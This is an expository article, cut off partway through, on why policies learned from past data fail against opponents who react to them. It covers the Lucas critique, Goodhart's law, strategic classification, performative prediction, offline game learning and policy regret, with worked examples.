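# Policies learned from past data, against opponents who adapt to them

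## Why past data can mislead against an opponent who reacts

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the choice may be random. A bank needs one to decide which payments to block, a police force to decide which roads to patrol, and a poker program to decide when to bluff. Many policies now come from a record, meaning data on past situations, the actions someone took in them and the outcomes. A learning program searches for the policy that would have done best on the record, and an organisation then uses that policy, often through a decision aid. A decision aid is a system that recommends actions to a person or organisation, who may follow or override them.

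Expecting a policy to do well from now on because it would have done best in the past assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) split this assumption into parts that usually go unstated. Stationarity means that the cases a policy meets in use follow the same probability distribution as the cases in training. Exogeneity means that the process generating the data does not respond to the policy. Both are built into the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, which uses a fixed function P(s′|s,a) for the probability that situation s′ follows when the decision-maker takes action a in situation s. Once other people or programs observe a policy π and respond to it, P is replaced by a function P<sub>π</sub> that differs from one policy to the next. This function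 can change even if nothing physical does, as when people drive differently on the same roads.

### Drift and reaction

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a bridge closing or a new payment app changing what an ordinary purchase looks like. The usual remedy for this ordinary drift is retraining, which means learning the policy again from newer records. Retraining works fairly well when the world changes little between updates. Adaptive shift is a change in the data that opponents cause by reacting to the policy, and retraining gives them a new policy to react to.

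Real data usually change partly in response to the model in use and partly on their own. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) represents the data in each period as a combination of a distribution that depends on the model and one that moves on its own, with a weight α between 0 and 1 for their relative strength. An analyst who knows only that the data have changed does not know α, and so cannot tell whether updating the model again will help.

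An opponent is adaptive if its behaviour depends on what it has observed of the policy, and oblivious otherwise. A smuggler who has memorised the patrol schedule is still oblivious in this sense if their truck can manage only one road, because the knowledge cannot change their route. Adapting does not take much intelligence. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes a simple game of removing stones from a pile in which the opponent becomes less likely to err at a position each time it reaches it. Any strategy that relies on those errors therefore becomes less effective over time. The paper's example from serious play is Libratus, a poker program that played a 120,000-hand match against humans and, between sessions, computed new responses to the bet sizes they had used most.

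### Two roads

A small example shows how much a defender can lose when an opponent reacts. Each night a patrol covers one of two roads and a smuggler sends one cargo down one of them. If they pick the same road, the patrol intercepts the cargo and the defender loses nothing. Otherwise the defender loses 3 if the cargo took road A and 1 if it took road B. The smuggler gains exactly what the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum.

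| Defender's loss | Smuggler takes A | Smuggler takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol on A | 0 | 1 |
| Patrol on B | 3 | 0 |

In the record, the smuggler took road A on 80% of nights, so the predicted loss per night is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "always patrol A" and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 for "always patrol B". If the patrol instead chooses at random, covering A with probability p, its predicted loss is 2.4 − 2.2p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the record gives no reason to randomise. A best response is the action or policy that does best against a given policy of the other side, and "always A" is the best response to the smuggler in the record.

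Once the smuggler sees the rule, every cargo goes by road B and the defender loses 1 a night, five times the predicted 0.2. The record was accurate and the patrol's arithmetic was right, but the prediction was correct only while the smuggler kept the same habits.

The natural repair is to retrain on the latest period. In that period every cargo went by road B, so "always B" has a predicted loss of zero. The smuggler sees the new rule before choosing, switches to road A, and the loss is 3. The next round of retraining sends the patrol back to A, for a loss of 1. Losses run 1, 3, 1, 3 and average 2, although every update promised a loss of zero. A patrol that had never retrained would have lost 1 a night, half as much. Collecting more data within each period would not help either, since a thousand nights of cargo on road B point to the same wrong answer as ten. (Retraining does not always go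 round in circles like this, and under some conditions it settles down.)

What does help is a mixed strategy, a policy that chooses among actions with set probabilities. If the patrol covers A with probability p, a smuggler on road A gets through with probability 1 − p and costs the defender 3(1 − p) on average, while a smuggler on road B costs p. An informed smuggler picks whichever is larger. Raising p lowers the one and raises the other, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal:

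3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.75.

The defender then loses 0.75 on average whichever road the smuggler takes. Knowing the probability doesn't help the smuggler, provided the night's draw stays secret. This is the patrol's maximin strategy, the policy with the best guaranteed result whatever the opponent does. The name comes from games scored in gains, where such a policy maximises the minimum gain.

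In a two-sided zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is how far its payoff against a best response falls below the payoff that the maximin strategy guarantees.

| Policy | Predicted loss from the record | Loss against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always B | 2.4 | 3 | 2.25 |
| A with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

"Always A" has low exploitability partly by luck, because it leaves open the road where the smuggler can take less. If the record were reversed, with the smuggler taking road B on 80% of nights, the predicted losses would be 0.8 for "always A" and 0.6 for "always B". The same learning procedure would then pick "always B", and an informed smuggler would take 3 a night. The mixed strategy is safer, but against a smuggler who sticks to the original record and never reacts, it loses 0.55 a night more than "always A". Designers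 of game-playing programs therefore look for ways to balance safety against better results with opponents who don't react.

The smuggler can do the same calculation. If the smuggler uses road A with probability q, a patrol on A loses 1 − q and a patrol on B loses 3q, and these are equal at q = 0.25. When the patrol covers A three nights in four and the smuggler uses it one night in four, neither side gains by changing alone. These policies form an equilibrium, meaning that each side's policy is a best response to the other's. In the record, the smuggler used A 80% of the time, far more than the equilibrium's 25%. This could have happened because the old patrols were mostly on road B. In that case, the 80% describes how the smuggler responded to the old policy, and nobody has yet observed a response to the new one.

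A patrol whose opponent can see its rule is playing a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy first and the other observes it and responds. In a zero-sum game, the best commitment is the maximin strategy, so moving first doesn't put the patrol at a disadvantage as long as it can commit to probabilities. If it must commit to a single road, its best choice is "always A", with a loss of 1.

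### Lucas on economic policy

Economists worried about this problem long before anyone trained a fraud filter. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted and so invalidate itself. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) presented the version that most influenced policy.

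Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that governments consulted on questions such as how much unemployment would fall if they put up with more inflation. These models had the form

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ, ε<sub>t</sub>),

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for government policy and other outside forces, ε is random noise and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To compare policies, they ran the model with different values of x and the same θ. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, who choose what suits them given what they expect to happen. A new policy changes what they expect, hence what they choose, hence θ. In Lucas's notation θ becomes θ(λ), where λ describes the policy in force, and past data reveal θ only for the policies of the past.

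Lucas's model of inflation shows how a real regularity can disappear when a government tries to exploit it. Sellers in the model see their own price but not the general price level. When their price rises by more than they expected, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more. Output therefore equals its trend plus a constant times the gap between actual and expected inflation. While average inflation stays steady for years, expected inflation does too, and an economist studying those years finds a stable link between higher inflation and higher output. If a government then raises average inflation to get the extra output, sellers come to expect the new average, the gap closes, and the extra output disappears.

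The error can be large. Earlier estimates of the effect of an investment tax credit assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. Lucas calculated the effect when firms know that credits come and go, and so hurry to invest while one lasts. For credits that are frequent but always short-lived, the effect was about 7 times as large as under the earlier assumption. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, it was about 4.5 times as large. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude, because they come from a deliberately simple model in which firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas expected more realistic delays to lower the 4.5 somewhat.

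Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and shifting them to match recent errors, a form of retraining that coped with slow drift in θ. Lucas also noted that some of that drift had other causes, such as technological change. The mistake was to treat success at short-range forecasting as evidence about what a new policy would do. A more elaborate model of how the economy moves over time does not answer the objection. Hardt and Recht point out in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that the models Lucas attacked were already dynamic, and that a change of policy undermines the evidence on which any such model rests.

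Lucas's remedy was for governments to follow rules that people know and understand, because people's responses then become regular enough to estimate, which they don't when a government improvises. Governments that want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". Similarly, a patrol that commits openly to 0.75 can work out in advance what it will lose, although the smuggler profits from the defender's loss while Lucas's citizens are only looking after their own affairs.

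### Goodhart on targets

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, came to a similar conclusion after a statistical relationship he had helped find broke down. His 1975 conference paper, republished in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*, looks back on the new approach to monetary control that Britain adopted in 1971. Until then the authorities had limited bank lending directly. In 1970 Goodhart and colleagues had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting the limits, since a stable relationship would let it manage the growth of money through interest rates alone.

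The limits were lifted in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributed much of it to the banks, which were now free to compete for deposits and competed so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. Nobody could have predicted this from the data, because a banking cartel had held the relations between different interest rates fixed for decades, and so nobody had any experience of what would happen when they moved (Goodhart, 2014, *Competition and Credit Control*).

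This episode and similar ones abroad led to the remark now known as Goodhart's law. In the 1997 wording, when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". Goodhart describes the remark as a jocular footnote. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it in 1997 in its more familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

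Whether or not Goodhart meant his law as a joke, there was evidence for it, and the evidence helps separate a reaction to policy from ordinary drift. Ordinary drift, such as an oil shock, should disturb several measures of money at once, whereas a reaction to policy should show up mainly in the measure the policy acts on. In Britain, the Bank of England's 1974 review, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, found that narrow money, roughly cash and current accounts, differed significantly from predictions in only a few quarters, while companies' holdings of broad money persistently outgrew the forecasts. Goodhart saw the same pattern in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The relationship that broke down most was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. A 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments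 in Monetary Economics*, cites a later comparison by Andersen in which the targeted measure again behaved differently from the others in each country.

This falls short of proof. The British break followed a change in the rules for banks, and the banks were seeking market share, not trying to defeat a target. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, countries tended to choose whichever measure had shown the most stable relationship up to that date. Anything chosen for its excellent past fit is likely to fit less well afterwards, even if nobody reacts, and this includes a policy chosen because it scored best on past data.

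### What decides the size of the loss

How much worse a learned policy does than predicted depends heavily on what the opponent can see. A smuggler who sees nothing keeps to old habits, so the predicted loss of 0.2 holds. If the smuggler knows the patrol's probabilities, the defender can hold the average loss to 0.75 at best. If the smuggler watches the patrol car leave the station each evening, the mixed strategy gives an average loss of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 a night, compared with 1 for "always A". Randomising helps only if the patrol's choice stays hidden until the smuggler has moved. Many opponents see only what happens to their own attempts and have to infer the patrol's rule from the cargoes they lose.

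Learning takes time, so its speed matters too. Suppose the patrol keeps "always A" for 100 nights and the smuggler needs 50 of them to catch on. The average loss is then (50 × 0.2 + 50 × 1) / 100 = 0.6, which is lower than the mixed strategy's 0.75. Over 100 nights, "always A" does better if the smuggler needs more than about 31 to catch on, so an exploitable policy can be the better choice against a slow learner. But the speed of learning may itself depend on the policy. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder a system exploits regularities in past data, the faster others adapt, because exploitation gives them a reason to. Their claim is theoretical and comes without measurements, but it fits the example, since a smuggler who loses four cargoes in five has a strong reason to look for another road.

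The opponent may also lose something by switching. Suppose road B is longer and adds 0.4 to the smuggler's costs per cargo, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum. If the patrol covers road A with probability p, the smuggler now gains an average of 3(1 − p) on road A and p − 0.4 on road B, which are equal at p = 0.85. A patrol that covers A just under 85% of the time keeps the smuggler on road A and loses about 0.45 a night instead of 0.75. If the extra cost were above 1, the smuggler would have no reason to move to road B even if the patrol always covered A.

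Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, study the statistical counterpart, in which the training data are clean and people later alter their own data at a known cost. For some forms of that cost, they derive predictions that manipulation cannot spoil. They score each candidate formula on the data as people would have altered them under that formula, rather than on the original data. This requires knowing the cost, which may be impossible to learn from past records. If the smuggler never had a reason to take the longer road, the records contain no information about what the detour would cost.

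## Theory: what a fixed record of past play cannot show

A defender who knows what an opponent would lose by changing tactics can predict the opponent's reaction. Some of the earliest detailed attempts at this involved spam filters, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past whatever rule is in use.

### Filters built with the spammer in mind

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) starts from naive Bayes, a common kind of spam filter. The filter scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the scores and blocks a message if the total is too high. In the paper's simplest game, a spammer can pad a message with extra words, losing 1 point for each word added and gaining 20 if the message gets through. The spammer will add as many as 20 of the most innocent-looking words if that gets the message past the filter.

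The researchers then built a second filter that allows for the padding. It estimates how likely it is that a spammer produced each incoming message by padding one that would have been blocked. On a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 ordinary ones, the original filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer started padding and all 481 afterwards. The second filter missed 93 of the padded messages and blocked no ordinary mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the second filter missed 164 spam messages and the original missed 408.

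In these simulations, the spammer followed exactly the strategy the second filter expected, and each side knew the other's costs. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting in the padding game, and play never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round became suspicious in the next, so spammers dropped them, and then the words looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two values, much as the retrained patrol's losses alternated between 1 and 3.

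Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, wrote the whole problem as a Stackelberg game. Let D be the past mail, w the filter's settings and L(w, D) the filter's loss on that mail. The two ways of training a filter are then:

- Ordinary training chooses w to minimise L(w, D).
- Stackelberg training chooses w to minimise L(w, R(w)), where R(w) is the mail that senders would produce in response to w.

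Senders choose R(w) to minimise their own costs, which combine the loss from blocked messages with the cost of departing from their past messages. The game need not be zero-sum, because a spammer wants to make money, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. A filter designed for the worst imaginable sender can therefore be needlessly cautious.

Brückner and Scheffer tested the idea on real mail by training filters on small samples from the oldest 4,000 messages in each of four collections and applying them to later mail. Their most successful version did significantly better than a standard filter in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It had almost no advantage on a collection that spanned only about three months, probably because the mail had hardly changed. Against an older model in which filter and sender move simultaneously, it won 16 comparisons and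 lost 14, so most of the benefit seems to come from modelling the sender at all, and little from the order of moves. The spammers in these collections were responding to the filters of their day, not the ones in the test. The results suggest that real spam changes in roughly the direction the model predicts, but they don't measure how spammers would respond to the new filters.

### A threshold that has to move

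*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studied a more general game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. The Contestant sees the rule and changes their features if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

A bank that decides on loans using only credit scores illustrates what Jury should do. Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and those with at least 50 will repay. Inflating a score costs an applicant 0.1 per point and doesn't make them more likely to repay. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant, so they will add up to 10 points if that gets them the loan.

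If the bank approves everyone who shows a score of at least 50, applicants with true scores between 40 and 50 inflate theirs, and the bank makes 100 bad loans. If it raises the threshold to 60, it makes no mistakes, because applicants will inflate their scores by at most 10 points to get a loan. Applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 inflate theirs to 60 and get their loans, while those below 50 find this too expensive. However, the 100 creditworthy applicants between 50 and 60 now pay an average of 0.5 each for loans they deserved anyway, and Jury's objective ignores this cost.

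Hardt and colleagues showed that a similar solution works with many features when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of moving from x to y is c<sub>2</sub>(y) − c<sub>1</sub>(x), or zero if that is negative. The first term depends only on where the person ends up, and the second only on where they started. The best rule is then a threshold on c<sub>2</sub>, and an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal one from labelled examples. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in all cases unless P = NP.

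Jury also has to know the cost of inflating a score. Suppose it is actually 0.2 per point, so that applicants will add only 5 points. A threshold of 60 then rejects 50 creditworthy applicants, while the old threshold of 50 would have accepted 50 uncreditworthy ones. Getting the cost wrong by a factor of two therefore removes the whole benefit of moving the threshold.

Smaller errors may do less harm. Hardt and colleagues took 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated spammers whose costs differed from those the algorithm assumed. Their method still beat a standard classifier, even when there was fairly little gaming. This test was also a simulation, but the section on field trials describes a manipulation-aware rule that researchers in Kenya tried on real people.

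Both Jury and Dalvi's filter face opponents who know the rule completely. Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they also give efficient methods for an attacker to learn enough about a simple linear filter to evade it. Keeping a rule secret may therefore only delay opponents' reaction. Another simplification is that everyone wants the same answer from the classifier. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) lets people prefer different outcomes.

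### When retraining settles down

A bank that knows nothing about its applicants' costs could simply retrain. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, works out when this succeeds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later survey of the same name builds on it. The 2020 paper replaces the single distribution of ordinary statistics with a map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises when the organisation uses policy θ. L(θ′ | θ) is the average loss of policy θ′ on data from D(θ).

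- An optimal point is a policy θ with the smallest possible L(θ | θ), which is the loss the organisation actually suffers after everyone has reacted.
- A stable point is a policy θ for which no other policy θ′ has a smaller L(θ′ | θ). Retraining on the data that θ produces gives θ back.

Retraining moves from the current policy θ to whichever θ′ minimises L(θ′ | θ). Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles at a unique stable point if

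ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, when the policy changes by one unit. This distance is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if it were a pile of earth. The strong convexity γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards as the policy moves away from the best one for the current data. When γ is large, one policy is clearly best for those data. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when either the data or the policy changes, so when β is small, new data change the policy only slightly.

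Each round of retraining changes the policy by at most εβ/γ times as much as the round before. If this ratio is one half, the changes at least halve each round, so after ten rounds they have shrunk at least a thousandfold. If the ratio is 1 or more, the changes may not shrink.

Suppose an app predicts how many cars will use a road. If it predicts an empty road, 1,000 cars come, and each car it predicts keeps b cars away. Retraining replaces the prediction f with 1,000 − bf. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition is b < 1. With b = 0.5, predictions that start at 1,000 go to 500, 750 and 625 and approach 667, where the forecast is correct. With b = 1.5, a forecast of 400 would still be correct, but predictions that start at 500 go to 250, 625, 62.5 and 906, and the swings keep growing.

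The two-road patrol breaks the condition in two ways. Its loss is linear in p, the probability of covering road A, so γ is zero. Its data also change abruptly, because the smuggler uses road A when p is just under 0.75 and road B when it is just over, so no finite ε bounds the reaction. Perdomo and colleagues showed that dropping any one of the three requirements (strong convexity, smoothness or low enough sensitivity) can stop retraining from converging.

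The theorem also takes D as fixed, so the same policy must produce the same data whenever it is used. This assumption fails if an opponent remembers last year's patrols or is still learning this year's. The basic theorem also concerns exact distributions, while real organisations have finite records. Perdomo and colleagues proved a finite-record version for full retraining, but it requires ε < γ/2β and a number of fresh records per round that grows exponentially with the number of features.

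### Why a stable policy can be a poor one

Suppose the bank starts with a threshold of 50 and retrains after each batch of loans, moving the threshold in whole points and only when a change looks better. Suppose also that it eventually learns who was creditworthy, including among the people it turned down (real banks rarely do). In the first batch, 100 bad applicants show a score of exactly 50, so the bank raises the threshold to 51. Most of those applicants then raise their scores to 51, and the bank raises the threshold again.

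The bank stops raising its threshold at 55. The 100 applicants who now show exactly 55 have true scores between 45 and 55, and half of them are creditworthy. Moving to 56 would appear to reject those 50 good applicants as well as the 10 whose true scores lie between 55 and 56. The bank therefore stays at 55 and makes 50 bad loans per batch, although a threshold of 60 would eliminate them.

| Threshold | Mistakes predicted from data gathered at 55 | Mistakes once applicants respond |
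|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 55 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 0 |

Based on the bank's data, the best policy in the table looks like the worst. More data collected under the same threshold would only make the bank more confident in this mistake. The bank could find the best policy by trying it, or by knowing how much applicants will do to get a loan.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case where retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the worst available policy. In a version with a single parameter θ, the loss is θ²/2 − θz and the data react to the policy so that z = 0.75θ. Here γ and β are both 1, so the sensitivity of 0.75 meets the condition. Given z, the best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the policy shrinks toward zero. But when the data's reaction is included, the loss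 is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. If θ can range from −10 to 10, either end gives a loss of −25, compared with 0 at the stable point.

The 2020 paper does prove that stable and optimal points lie within 2Kε/γ of each other, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In this example K is 10, so the bound is 15, which is useless when the true distance is 10. The bound helps only when reactions are weak or the loss depends little on the data. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the map D and then choosing the policy that does best under the estimated reactions.

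Whether a stable policy is good enough also depends on how far the players' interests conflict. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that stable points correspond to equilibria and optimal points to the best commitment in a Stackelberg game. In a two-player zero-sum game with an opponent who best-responds, an equilibrium and the best commitment give the defender the same result, so a stable patrol is also a maximin patrol. The bank's game is not zero-sum, since both sides gain when a creditworthy applicant gets a loan, so a stable policy can be worse than the best one.

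### Two results from 2026

Finding a stable point can be hard for any method, not just simple retraining. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that once εβ/γ rises even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete in general. This makes it as hard as finding an equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the policy. How far above 1 the problem becomes hard depends on the precision required, and efficient methods exist in a very narrow band just past 1. These are worst-case results, so the problem may still be easy for a particular bank or patrol.

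Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Hardt assumes that outcomes contain some part that doesn't depend on the policy, such as the real quality of a video whose popularity also depends on how prominently a platform displays it. The average outcome is then s + bf, where s is this stable signal, f is the current prediction and b is the strength of the reaction. Adding a penalty δf² for large predictions changes the retraining step to

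f<sub>new</sub> = (s + bf) / (1 + δ).

This converges whenever 1 + δ is larger than the absolute value of b, so a large enough δ makes it converge however strong the reaction is. In the traffic example, s is 1,000 and b is −1.5. The sign is negative because predicting more cars keeps some drivers away. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 1,000/3.5, or about 286.

That is well below the correct forecast of 400, so the penalty makes the predictions converge but also makes them less accurate. If s and b stay constant, though, three successive predictions are enough to work out b and recover the correct forecast. If b is the same for every road, the penalised predictions also put the roads in the right order. But if a second road has a signal of 800 and its drivers ignore the app, its prediction settles at 800/2 = 400, and the road with the weaker signal ranks first. When s and b drift over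 time, three predictions are no longer enough to work out either of them.

Anagnostides and colleagues had warned that a stronger penalty can destroy the equilibria worth finding. Which side is right depends largely on whether a useful stable signal exists. A fraud detector may have one if some traces of fraud are too hard to hide. The two-road patrol has none, because the smuggler's road depends entirely on the patrol's policy. Switching from one road to the other is also very different from the proportional reaction in Hardt's basic model.

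### What a record of a game must contain

So far the defender has been able to collect new data after each change of policy. Sometimes the defender has only one record and has to learn the whole game from it.

When nobody reacts to the learner's choices, a narrow record can be enough to learn a good policy. Suppose a driver chooses among three routes whose traffic doesn't depend on the choice. The record contains many trips on the first route, which takes 30 minutes, some on the second, which takes 40, and none on the third. A cautious learning program treats whatever it has not seen as bad and picks the first route. If that is the best route, not knowing about the third does no harm. Researchers have proved that this principle, known as pessimism, also works for sequences of decisions, where a record that covers one optimal policy is enough to learn a nearly optimal one.

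*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) showed that this is not enough in a two-player zero-sum game. In their counterexample, a defender chooses a<sub>1</sub> or a<sub>2</sub>, an attacker chooses b<sub>1</sub> or b<sub>2</sub>, and the record covers three of the four combinations. The table gives the defender's payoff, which the attacker wants to keep low.

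| Defender's payoff | Attacker plays b<sub>1</sub> | Attacker plays b<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a<sub>1</sub> | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Defender plays a<sub>2</sub> | not in the record: 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is a<sub>1</sub> against b<sub>1</sub>, and the defender can guarantee 0.25. If it is 1, the equilibrium is a<sub>2</sub> against b<sub>2</sub>, and the defender can guarantee 0.75. The record contains both equilibrium combinations, but no number of further observations of the same three cells would show whether the missing payoff is 0 or 1.

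A defender who assumes the worst plays a<sub>1</sub> and is guaranteed 0.25, but in the second game gives up 0.5 of what they could have guaranteed. The best hedge is to play each action half the time, which leaves the defender 0.125 short of the maximin result in either game. Unlike the driver, the defender cannot ignore the unseen cell, because the attacker may choose the action that leads to it.

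What the record needs is unilateral coverage: every combination in which at least one side plays its equilibrium strategy while the other does anything at all. The defender's equilibrium strategy against every possible attack shows how good its guarantee is. Every alternative defence against the attacker's equilibrium strategy shows that none of them could guarantee more. The record can leave out combinations in which both sides depart from equilibrium. Cui and Du proved that no weaker coverage condition works for all such games, and that unilateral coverage is enough for an algorithm that applies pessimism separately to each side. The error in its learned strategies shrinks roughly in proportion to

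√(C S A B H³ / n),

where n is the number of recorded games, S the number of situations, A and B the numbers of actions on each side, and H the number of steps in a game. C grows when the necessary combinations are rare in the record. Halving the error takes about four times as many games.

An organisation usually cannot check unilateral coverage in advance, because the condition refers to an equilibrium it has not yet found. It can check whether every combination of actions appears in the record, but that is a much stronger condition. Past opponents had little reason to try attacks that worked badly against the old defence, so a record of sensible play tends to lack the attacks that a new policy would encourage. The theorem also assumes that the record lists both sides' actions and the payoff each time, but a customs service may know little about the cargoes it failed to stop. A record also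 cannot cover an action that nobody has thought of yet, such as a tunnel that uses neither road.

### Copying an expert whose threats always worked

Many decision aids learn by imitation. They copy what experienced people recommended and never estimate payoffs at all. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, examined what happens when the people receiving the recommendations are free to ignore them. They compare an expert with a learner that copies the expert, using two measures:

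- The value gap is how much worse off anyone is under the learner than under the expert, assuming that everyone follows the advice.
- The regret of an adviser is the most that any one person could gain by departing from the advice while the others follow it. The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's.

In a simple example, a dispatcher advises a haulier which of two roads to register for at the start of a season, then sends an inspector to one of them each day. The inspector earns a fixed wage and always follows instructions. On road A, the haulier earns 5 a day with or without inspections. Road B is closed to heavy lorries, and using it earns the haulier 8 a day if the inspector stays away but only 3, after fines, if the inspector comes. The dispatcher recommends road A and would send the inspector to road B every day if the haulier registered there. The haulier knows this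 and stays on road A, so the dispatcher sends the inspector there every day.

On every day in the record, therefore, the haulier and the inspector are both on road A. A program that learns from the record recommends road A and sends the inspector there, as the dispatcher did. Nothing in the record shows what to do if the haulier registers for road B, and the simplest way to extend the program's policy to that case is to leave the inspector on road A.

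| Haulier's daily earnings | Follows the advice | Registers for road B |
|---|---|---|
| Under the dispatcher | 5 | 3 |
| Under the copy | 5 | 8 |

The value gap is zero. The dispatcher's regret is also zero, because the haulier would lose 2 a day by leaving road A. Under the copy, the haulier would gain 3 a day by leaving, or 300 over a 100-day season. Tang and colleagues proved more generally that a learner can match the expert perfectly in every situation the expert reached and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game. Unlimited data from the expert's normal operation would not help.

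Their analysis splits the haulier's gain from disobeying the copy into three parts:

1. The difference between copy and dispatcher after the haulier disobeys: 8 − 3 = 5.
2. What the haulier would have gained by disobeying the dispatcher: 3 − 5 = −2.
3. The difference between dispatcher and copy while the haulier obeys: 5 − 5 = 0.

These add up to 3. Ordinary imitation reduces only the last part, but the damage comes from the 5 at the top, which depends on advice the dispatcher never had to give. The record is so uninformative because the dispatcher's threat always worked and therefore never had to be carried out.

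Tang and colleagues offer two remedies. One is an algorithm for records that include the situations a deviation can lead to, perhaps because people sometimes disobeyed by mistake. It gives more weight to situations that are rare in the record but matter after a deviation. Plain copying also has a guarantee for such records, but its error bound is larger by a factor of 1/c, where c measures how well the record covers those situations. With c = 0.01, the bound is 100 times as large. Tang and colleagues show that plain copying's error does scale with 1/c in the worst case.

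The other remedy is to ask the expert during training. The program works out where a disobedient haulier could end up and asks the dispatcher what they would recommend there. This removes the need for a record of past disobedience, but it requires an expert who is still available and whose answers match what they would really do. A dispatcher whose hauliers have always stayed on road A would be answering questions about situations they have never faced.

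## Theory: learning while the opponent watches

A program that keeps learning while in use can observe what hauliers do when they disobey, so it doesn't have to query a dispatcher. But the hauliers also see what the program does, and may change their behaviour in response. Researchers usually judge such a learner by its regret, which is how much worse it did than some simple alternative would have done. When opponents react, there are two ways to calculate how the alternative would have done, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

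### Two kinds of regret

Suppose a firm pays a supplier every month, either promptly or late. The supplier delivers quickly in the first month. After that, it delivers quickly only if the firm paid promptly the month before.

| Firm's monthly profit | Supplier delivers quickly | Supplier delivers slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays promptly | 3 | 0 |
| Firm pays late | 4 | 1 |

A payment program that always pays late earns 4 in the first month and 1 in every month after that. There are two ways to compare this with prompt payment:

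| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always late | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Always prompt, with the same deliveries as above | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Always prompt, with the supplier reacting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best single action against the moves the opponent actually made. The program's ordinary regret was zero, because paying late was the best reply to every delivery. Policy regret compares the learner with the best single action if the opponent had reacted to that action from the start. The program's policy regret was 7, and after 100 months it would be 197, while its ordinary regret would still be zero.

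Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, gave the general definitions. Let f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) be the learner's loss in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Over T rounds:

- Ordinary regret is Σ f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) − min<sub>y</sub> Σ f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>, y).
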